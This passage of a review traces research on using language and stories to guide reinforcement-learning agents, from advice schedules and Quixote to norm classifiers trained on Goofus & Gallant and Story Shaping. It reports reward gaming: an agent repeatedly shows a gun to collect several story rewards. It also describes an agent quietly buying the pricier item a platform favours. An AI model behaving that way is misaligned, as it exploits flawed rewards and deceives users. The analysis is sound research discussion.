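| | Almost always | 0.056 | 3,408 |
| | Selectively | 0.122 | 75 |
| Go to an object among distractors | Never | 0.124 | 0 |
| | Almost always | 0.054 | 3,413 |
| | Selectively | 0.116 | 59 |

Selective advice helped on the first task but made no reliable difference on the second. The timing of the calls mattered less than their number. When Shihab and colleagues let another agent make the same number of calls early in training, without judging which states needed them, it did about as well as the selective agent. This result is more favourable to Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl's fading schedule than the single-seed comparisons with uncertainty-based weighting are. However, the advisers in this study were weak and the agents had little time to learn.

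Shihab and colleagues also tried to block bad advice. Before following a suggestion, the agent compared a cautious estimate of that action's value with optimistic estimates for the alternatives. When the researchers corrupted some of the advice, this check let through about 47% of the corrupted suggestions and 65% of the correct ones. With half the advice corrupted, agents earned slightly more reward with the check switched off, because the check also rejected so much good advice.

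Other advisers are trained on the task before they give any advice. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison trained theirs on 21,500 states, each labelled with the best action by a program that could already solve the puzzle. Running the model repeatedly to measure its uncertainty raised the total reward over training by only about 2% compared with a single run. Bhatta and colleagues found a larger benefit from repeated runs, which raised their agent's success rate from 94.0% to 99.9% of games on a small grid and from 72.3% to 99.7% on a larger one. But their adviser also depended on a program that could compute the shortest solution, and a task with such a program has little need for a learning agent.

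Kadkol and Wong give the most detailed account of how an agent recovers from bad advice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote rules for fetching a key, unlocking a door and picking up a box, and the researchers replaced one or two of the skills in these rules with random actions. They compared two ways of using the advice before the agent began to learn. One trained the agent's Q-values on the recommended actions. The other estimated how promising each state was and gave every action in that state the same initial Q-value, so the agent started without a preference for the recommended actions. In both cases, the rules continued to guide some of the agent's exploration.

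Agents that started with the recommended actions did well at first, then fell almost to zero before recovering to scores of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 when one skill was missing. With equal initial values, scores did not collapse, and most agents missing one skill reached about 0.9 within half a million steps. The slowest of these agents had random actions in place of the rule for finding the box. Its damaged rules alone scored about 0.2, but the agent caught up with the others near the end of training. When the rule for reaching the door was also missing, the score levelled off around 0.6, while an agent without advice scored near zero.

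However, random actions are a mild form of bad advice. An agent that wanders at random will sometimes find the box, but one that follows a rule to turn away from it may take far longer.

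## Riedl's wider aim: language in place of hand-written rewards

In the Frogger work, language helped an agent reach a goal that the researchers had already defined numerically. Riedl and Harrison had earlier proposed using language to set the goal itself. In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), they argued that programmers can't list every value an agent should respect, so the agent has to learn them. They hypothesized that software able to understand a culture's stories could learn the values its members hold but rarely spell out. Riedl said in WABE's *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values* that stories "implicitly encode the values of the writers".

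Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), a press release with the same title as the paper, gives the example of a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. If only speed counts, the best plan is to rob the pharmacy. A programmer could add a penalty for theft, but the robot might then push to the front of the queue, which would need another penalty.

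### How Quixote turns stories into reward

Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, builds a reward function from stories. In *Learning From Stories* (2016), Harrison and Riedl tested it on a simulated bank robbery with a robber called John, a teller called Sally, and the police. The simulation allows 97 different actions, such as handing over money, showing a gun or pressing the alarm.

Quixote started from 60 short stories in which workers on Mechanical Turk described how a robbery would go, in simple sentences with one verb each. The software grouped sentences with similar meanings into plot events, discarded sentences that fit no group, and worked out the orders in which the events could happen. This gave about 350,000 possible plots, most differing only in the order of events.

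The software then matches events to actions. It represents each sentence and each action's label as a list of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. If the average similarity for an event is above a threshold, the action counts as performing that event. Quixote removes any event that matches no action.

The remaining plots form a *trajectory tree*, in which each path from the root to the end of a branch is one plot. The agent keeps track of its place in the tree. An action that advances the plot earns twice its similarity score, and every other action earns −1. The tree prevents an agent with a reward for entering the bank from walking in and out forever, because the agent collects the reward once and then has to move on to the next event.

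Harrison and Riedl first tried two simple rewards, but neither produced a sequence that matched any of the stories. When the agent earned its reward for reaching any ending, the police immediately arrived and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward required John to leave with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register himself, took the money and left without speaking to Sally.

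The story reward produced a robbery that followed one of the plots when events were matched to actions by hand. Automatic matching gave mixed results, depending on the threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Points in the tree | What the characters learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery without the police, whose actions matched no event |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Much the same robbery as with matching by hand |
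| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | John shows Sally the gun again and again |

At 0.6 the software accepted false matches. For example, it matched "John sees Sally" to one of the 97 actions, though none is a real equivalent. Showing the gun counted as many different events, each with a reward of at least 1.2, while most other actions had a penalty of 1. The tree stops an agent from being rewarded twice for the same event, but not from using one action to earn rewards for several. Harrison and Riedl found the problem by looking at what John did. Their own test had missed it because the path through the tree was still a valid plot.

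An agent that maximizes a reward derived from language will exploit errors in that reward as readily as errors in a hand-written one. Stricter matching helps, but at a threshold of 0.8 it missed the police, and matching by hand brings back some of the work that stories should save. The Frogger method is safer in this respect because a misread sentence can waste the agent's time but never gives it a reward.

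The experiment also supports only part of the 2016 argument. Quixote taught its characters to rob a bank the way people describe bank robberies. It would teach a robot to behave well in a pharmacy only if people's stories about pharmacies described polite customers.

### Telling good conduct from bad

Many stories are about crime, cruelty and revenge, so an agent could learn these too. Riedl replied in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) that writers tend to give their protagonists the values they want to see in good citizens. Georgia Tech described Quixote as rewarding an agent for acting like the protagonist and not the antagonist. But no step in the published procedure identifies a protagonist, and the main character in the robbery stories is the robber.

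Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Norms from Stories*, avoided the problem by choosing stories that come with labels. In *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic strip, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. The group, which included Riedl and Harrison, took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained language models to tell the two boys' behaviour apart. The best model, a version of BERT, classified 90.8% of unfamiliar sentences correctly, up from 61.4% before training on the comic. Twenty people given the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. The model probably scored higher because it had learned the comic's conventions as well as general norms.

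A better test is whether the model works on other stories. Frazier and colleagues tried it on *Plotto*, a 1928 book of plot ideas for writers, and on plot summaries of science fiction. Without further training, the best models scored 74.1% on *Plotto* and 73.1% on science fiction. However, the reported precision and recall imply that about 74% of the *Plotto* test sentences belonged to one class, so always choosing that class would have scored about as well. The same calculation for science fiction gives 63%, which the model clearly beat. Further training on labelled sentences from each source raised the best scores to 83.8% for *Plotto* and 87.4% for science fiction.

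*Plotto* also shows how much editing a collection of stories may need before an agent learns from it. The researchers cut its 1,462 plot ideas to 900 by removing those that were openly racist or misogynistic.

Norms also differ between cultures, and Frazier and colleagues say their model reflects American ones but that anyone can retrain it on labelled stories from another society. Retraining works only if people within that society agree on its norms. Five American workers labelled each test sentence, and the researchers dropped 345 of the 900 *Plotto* sentences because more than one worker dissented. For science fiction they required unanimity and lost 355 of 800 sentences. The scores above therefore cover only the clearer cases. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, likewise describes human values as multiple, competing and highly sensitive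 to context.

Frazier and colleagues name two further weaknesses. The model evaluates each sentence without information about earlier events. Someone could also train an agent to prefer Goofus's behaviour by swapping the labels. They suggest that demonstrations of good behaviour could correct such an agent, but a person who swapped the labels on purpose would be unlikely to provide them.

### A judge that stays in place

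Two years later the group used the comic-trained model to influence agents. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) call such a model a *normative prior*, because it provides an estimate of which behaviour fits social norms before the agent has learned anything about its task. They built three text games in which good conduct can conflict with the task. Crowd workers wrote three descriptions of each action for the model to evaluate.

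The researchers combined the task and the norms in two ways. The first multiplied the task reward by the model's approval score for the action, or by that score minus its disapproval score. The second, a form of policy shaping, left the reward unchanged and used the model's scores to re-rank the available actions.

| Game | Task reward only | Reward multiplied by norm score | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
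| Playground: get ready for a match, with optional chances to help or annoy teammates | Ignores the optional actions | About 40% normative actions, using approval alone | About 40% normative actions |
| Superhero: stop a robbery, by a short violent route or a longer peaceful one | Mostly the violent route | Almost always the peaceful route | Usually the peaceful route |
| Clerk: stamp forms, losing the reward for one form each time the agent helps or consults somebody | No help for others | Almost no help for others | Much more help, but about 40% of the best task score |

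In the policy-shaping version, the model re-ranks the actions at every step, and Al Nahian and colleagues describe no schedule for weakening this norm signal. By their count, this agent was two to six times as normative throughout training. The Frogger advice, by contrast, fades, because an agent no longer needs advice about a route once it knows the way. In Clerk World, helping people always reduces the agent's reward, so an agent whose norm signal faded would eventually learn to stop helping.

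Multiplying the reward probably failed in Clerk World because helping a customer earns no task reward, and zero multiplied by any score is still zero. This doesn't explain why the same method produced helpful behaviour in Playground World.

The policy-shaping formula also has a flaw. Ordinary policy shaping multiplies probabilities, but this version multiplies the raw scores from which the agent calculates its probabilities, and those can be negative. If the agent's scores are 2 for stamping a form and 1 for helping a customer, and the norm model's are 0.5 and 2, the products are 1 and 2, so the agent helps 73% of the time. Subtracting 3 from both of the agent's scores leaves its own policy unchanged, but the products become −0.5 and −4, and it helps only 3% of the time. Al Nahian and colleagues don't report how often scores were negative.

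Their figures also give reason to doubt the model's judgment. On average, its approval exceeded its disapproval by 0.13 for annoying teammates and by 0.11 for sharing ideas. Shooting the robbers scored slightly higher than persuading them to surrender. Walking north, south, east or west always scored below zero, which may have lowered the task score in Clerk World, where the agent has to walk around to find the forms. The wording of the descriptions also affected the results. In Superhero World, an agent strongly preferred good actions with two of the three sets of descriptions but mixed good and bad actions with the other.

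The measure of success is also loose. It counts any available action as normative if the task doesn't require it and it doesn't make the task fail. Taken literally, this includes annoying a teammate. The experiments show that a norm model can change what an agent does and make it worse at its task, but they are weak evidence that the agent behaved better. Another norm model could replace this one, though the researchers concede that suitable collections of stories are uncommon.

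### One story as a source of reward

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) again uses stories as reward, but it needs only one story, whereas Quixote needed dozens about the same event. Software converts the story into a set of simple facts, such as "you drink coffee", and builds a similar set from what happens in a text game. Whenever the agent adds a fact that also appears in the story, it earns a bonus on top of the game's score. It earns another bonus for discovering any new fact. The method ignores the order of events, and the story can mention things that don't exist in the game.

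In one of the games, the player has to get up and go to work. An ordinary agent left the house in about 7 steps. An agent with a story about a morning routine took about 16, because it also did things like showering and eating breakfast. Both always won, and the two agents had identical win rates in all three everyday games that Peng and colleagues tried.

The researchers' automatic measure of common sense is circular, because it adds up the same bonus that the agent trained on. Their survey is more useful. People who read transcripts of the morning game judged the story agent's actions more sensible 64% of the time and the ordinary agent's 9% of the time, with the rest undecided. The result was similar for a shopping game, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for a visit to the doctor. Comparisons had as few as ten judges.

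In a fantasy game, Peng and colleagues used stories about a thief, a thug, a tramp and an adventurer. Judges picked out the agent with the right character in between 58% and 73% of their judgements. The result is useful for game designers, but it also confirms that the method will teach whatever conduct the story contains, so a person has to choose a good story.

### Three roles for language

Language has three different jobs in this research, and mistakes in reading it have different consequences.

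| Work | What language provides | Task reward | Influence over time | Likely result of misread language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues (Frogger) | Advice on what to try | Hand-written | Fades | Slower learning |
| Harrison and Riedl (Quixote) | The reward | Built from stories | Lasts | The agent pursues the wrong goal |
| Peng and colleagues (Story Shaping) | Extra reward | The game's own score | Lasts | The agent picks up pointless or unwanted habits |
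| Al Nahian and colleagues (policy-shaping version) | A separate judge of conduct | Hand-written | Lasts | The agent avoids good actions or favours bad ones |

Only Quixote replaces the hand-written task reward, and even there the researchers chose the values 2 and −1 because they worked.

The 2018 Frogger paper uses language only as advice on what to try. It never mentions value alignment, and its stated purpose is to make teaching easier for people. Its connection to Riedl's wider aim is inferred from the authors' other work, where easier teaching and value alignment did overlap. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl presented Quixote as a way for people who can't program to train game characters, while their other 2016 paper described story-based rewards as a way to teach values. Harrison also told WABE that teaching values by demonstration or critique would take too much of people's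 time, a complaint similar to the one that opens the Frogger paper.

### Written principles and Riedl's recent views

In 2016 Riedl imagined feeding a computer all the stories of a culture and having it work out the values behind them. Large language models have since come close to the first step, because their training text includes huge numbers of books and web pages. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that such text isn't held to any set of human values, and that early models often produced harmful output. Training on a wide range of text was clearly not enough to prevent this. But these models aren't a clean test of the 2016 hypothesis, since their training text included far more than stories and they learned only to predict the next word.

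Developers therefore add alignment training. As Riedl and Desai describe it, a model first learns from examples of preferred answers. A second model, which is either trained on human judgements or is itself a language model, then scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Specification of February 2025, for example, sets out 50 principles. One of them, the "chain of command", puts the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's.

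Unlike a story, a written principle is explicit. The developer chooses it, outsiders can read it and object to it, and it can specify in advance whose instructions take priority. *Goofus & Gallant* provides only examples, and a model trained on them may learn the wrong lesson, such as that walking south is bad. But a written principle still has to cover cases its writers didn't foresee. Riedl and Desai repeat the premise of the 2016 argument, that nobody can list all acceptable behaviours or all the necessary constraints, and add that AI researchers have not agreed on which values to use.

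Their own remedy comes from the law on human agents, such as brokers, who act for someone else. They want developers to also require agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they represent. Suppose a user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. If the platform has a deal with the more expensive seller and has told the agent to favour it, the agent may buy at $450 without revealing the cheaper offer. The agent has been helpful and stayed within budget, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The chain of command makes this problem more likely because it ranks the platform above the user.

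In 2025 Riedl and Harrison, with Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, again recommended stories as a source of values in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment*. They now argued for small collections meant to teach children, instead of large ones from the internet that may reproduce the biases of online communities. They also tried to label the principle behind each action, such as being responsible. Three workers judged each of 400 examples, choosing from 27 principles, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The same action often fitted several principles. The paper's model for labelling behaviour as good or bad had trouble classifying an example in which a boy breaks his father's camera and then apologizes.

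In *Fascinating*, a December 2026 Georgia Tech interview about *Star Trek*, Riedl discussed what people can learn from stories about AI. He pointed out that the crew in one series has computers that could replace everyone on board but chooses to keep human expertise and decisions. He took this as a reminder that society has the same choice.
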